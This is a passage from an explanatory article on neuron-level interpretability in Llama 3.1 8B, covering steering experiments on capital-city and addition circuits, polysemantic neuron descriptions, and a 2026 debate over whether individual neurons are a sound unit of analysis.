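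Arora and colleagues tested each group by multiplying its neurons' activations by a constant α between −4 and 4 and recording the model's top answers. Scaling any group except "state" changed the top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states instead.

This is good evidence that the labelled groups affect the answer in different ways, but weaker evidence that the model's whole computation is this orderly, because the other 234 neurons are not in the diagram. Arora and colleagues also chose a value of α for each group. Steering random groups from the same 257 neurons, with α chosen in the same way, would show how often a sensible-looking change arises by chance.

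The group labels are tidier than the descriptions of the individual neurons. According to those descriptions, one of the two Dallas neurons responds primarily to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the capital neurons is about Washington, D.C., and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". A Houston neuron can help a model connect Dallas to Texas, but it does so as part of a group.

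Neuron 8079 in layer 23 (L23/N8079) had the highest score in the group that promotes saying a capital. Arora and colleagues varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value on all 50 questions in their dataset. On most of the questions, changing this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL where swapping one neuron changed the answer as expected. The new result is an advance, although the models, tasks and interventions differ.

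### Twelve neurons left out

Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from the circuits in these case studies because they appeared in every dataset and at many token positions, and so gave no task-specific information.

Shilov and colleagues found neurons like these while searching for groups of neurons that work together in Llama 3.1 8B. They define an "always on" neuron as one that ranks among the five most important in its layer on more than 20% of prompts, and found 17. At least three of them (L2/N4786, L5/N7012 and L13/N4208) are also on the list of 12. In the test of the six neurons that promote a vowel after "an", four always-on neurons stayed active alongside the six.

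Leaving such neurons out makes a circuit easier to read, but they may still be important. They may serve one general function on every token, such as keeping activations at a suitable size, or they may take part in many unrelated computations. Circuit diagrams that omit them therefore can't show how mixed the model's most widely used neurons are.

### Two signs and two descriptions

Arora and colleagues interpret a neuron's positive and negative activations separately because the two signs have opposite effects on the output. "L23/N8079−" refers to the negative activations of neuron 8079 in layer 23.

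Choi and colleagues (2024) generated the descriptions automatically for the chat model. They had a language model write 20 candidates for each neuron and kept the one from which a trained simulator best predicted the neuron's activations. As with OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, the best candidate can still be a poor description.

Several neurons in the agreement circuits have quite different descriptions for their two signs. The first three rows below follow Arora and colleagues' own reading of the neurons' examples, and the last two use the automatic descriptions.

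| Neuron | Positive activations | Negative activations |
|---|---|---|
| L19/N12056 | Spanish and Portuguese forms of "can" | Plural subjects in English, such as "they" |
| L30/N13476 | The end of joined names, such as "Chen and Sandino" | Plural nouns and verbs in other languages |
| L30/N11158 | The English word "it" | Russian nouns and pronouns |
| L25/N8600 | The word "Times" | Words that introduce lists or examples |
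| L31/N5187 | "There" and "Here" | The letter "G" in the context of train stations |

The first two neurons may be less mixed than they look. Two people joined by "and" take a plural verb, and the Spanish and Portuguese forms of "can" seem to be mostly plural too. The last two are much harder to explain by a single role. They look like typical polysemantic neurons, although each has some measurable effect on the choice between "has" and "have".

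Treating each sign as a separate unit would remove much of this mixture. This is sensible for gated neurons, but it doubles the number of units and doesn't help when a neuron mixes several things within one sign.

### One job on a test, others elsewhere

As with the swaps in GPT-2 XL, a clean effect on one task doesn't show whether a neuron has other roles. If L23/N8079 also helped the model predict chess moves, the steering results would be the same, because none of the 50 questions involves chess.

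The addition experiments show how much a neuron's role in a task can differ from its description. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose scores depended on a digit of the answer.

| Neuron | When it matters in addition | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|
| L28/N10436− | The answer ends in 7 | Years such as 2017 or 1797, in text about US presidents or history |
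| L24/N8034+ | The tens digit is 6 | Historical context, notably Lyndon B. Johnson |
| L21/N10677− | The answer ends in 1 | The word "and" before lists |
| L24/N9147+ | The tens digit is 8 | Mentions of films or television shows |

L21/N10677− separates sums that end in 1 from other sums almost perfectly. In 99.9% of pairs with one of each, its score is higher on the sum that ends in 1. Someone who saw only the addition data would call it a neuron for answers ending in 1, but its description is about the word "and".

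The first two neurons probably have one role each. A neuron for numbers ending in 7 would fire on 2017, and Johnson was president from 1963 to 1969, so text about him contains many years with a 6 in the tens place. The film neuron could respond to the 1980s in the same way, though its description doesn't mention a decade. The "and" neuron has no obvious link of this kind. It might respond to some numerical pattern that isn't in the description, or it might have two roles.

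Measuring each neuron's activation on chosen texts would help to decide. If the film neuron responds to a decade, it should fire on "84 apples" and on a film from 1984, but not on a film from 1951 or a review without dates. Ablating it on the same texts would show whether the model uses it in each case. Arora and colleagues don't report such tests, so for most neurons in the tables, the evidence for a second role meets only the first half of Barez and colleagues' stricter definition of polysemanticity.

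The interpretation of L23/N8079 is better supported than most. Its description, 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals', comes from a separate study of activations and closely fits the steering results, so the neuron's role seems to extend beyond the 50 questions. But the description covers only the neuron's negative activations, and steering it on questions about capitals doesn't show how it affects predictions on other text. The most useful next step would be to ablate it throughout a large, varied corpus and read the passages where the model's predictions change most.

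### The dispute over neurons as units

Most interpretability researchers had moved on from neurons by the time this work appeared. An influential reason was *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic compared dictionary features from Claude 3 Sonnet with the model's neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They also read examples for random neurons, which typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Graduate teaching reflects the same shift. The interpretability chapter of the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), has sections on superposition and sparse autoencoders but none on neurons themselves.

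The Claude result and the Llama result can both be right, because they answer different questions. Suppose that each neuron in a group has a correlation of 0.3 with a feature and that their errors are independent. The average of n such neurons (each scaled to the same spread) has a correlation with the feature of

r_n = 0.3√n / √(1 + 0.09(n − 1))

This is 0.81 for 20 neurons and 0.95 for 100. A small fraction of the layer would carry nearly all of the feature's information, even though no single neuron would be a good substitute for it. Real errors are not independent, so real groups would probably have to be larger.

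In late 2026, several researchers went further and argued that neurons are mostly not mixed. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis in an October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata co-wrote the paper on the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, but now thinks the field misread its classic examples. On this view, neurons group related things in ways that people at first fail to recognise, and problems in InceptionV1's design made its last layers look incoherent. The essay reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in better architectures of the same size trained on the same data, though these are image models rather than language models.

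In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested language neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. They grouped each neuron's activity by which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had either one group or one that mattered far more than the rest. They still call some neurons "genuinely polysemantic", and describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role for "Tornado".

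Grouping by function can change whether a neuron with seemingly unrelated inputs counts as mixed. Shilov and colleagues cite a finding by Feucht and colleagues (2026) that 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B carry out addition both in sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. These neurons could look mixed in a list of activating texts, but they do the same arithmetic each time.

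Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the chat model is a similar case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it promotes "John" both in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron's output suits both. The automatic description from Choi and colleagues doesn't mention "John" because it covers only what makes the neuron fire. This is another reason to be careful with the mixed descriptions in the agreement and addition circuits.

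Shone and Dunlap also estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron adds the same vector whenever it fires with a given sign, so if many vectors contained two unrelated concepts, this figure should be much higher. But the estimate doesn't rule out neurons that add one concept when positive and another when negative. It is also somewhat at odds with the work of Avrahamy and colleagues, who could remove separate groups of tokens from a single neuron's output weights. The two methods may differ in what they count as unrelated.

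The dispute is also about how few neurons a model needs on each token. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the blocks chosen for each token, and the loss rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. The required share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Fully explaining a single prediction therefore means reading many more neurons in a larger model. Neither figure measures how many roles each neuron has.

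Evidence from ordinary text is weaker than evidence from chosen tasks. Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of up to 128 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were necessary and sufficient for a prediction within at least one layer. They found one for 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline, though the method could have missed some groups. It also places each neuron in only one group at each setting, while Shilov and colleagues point out that a neuron may belong to several.

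Neurons can be useful even if this dispute remains unresolved. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering several open models with single neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The labels gave the classifiers an advantage, but polysemanticity may also contribute to the difference, because steering uses only a neuron's output vector, while detection depends on everything that makes the neuron fire.
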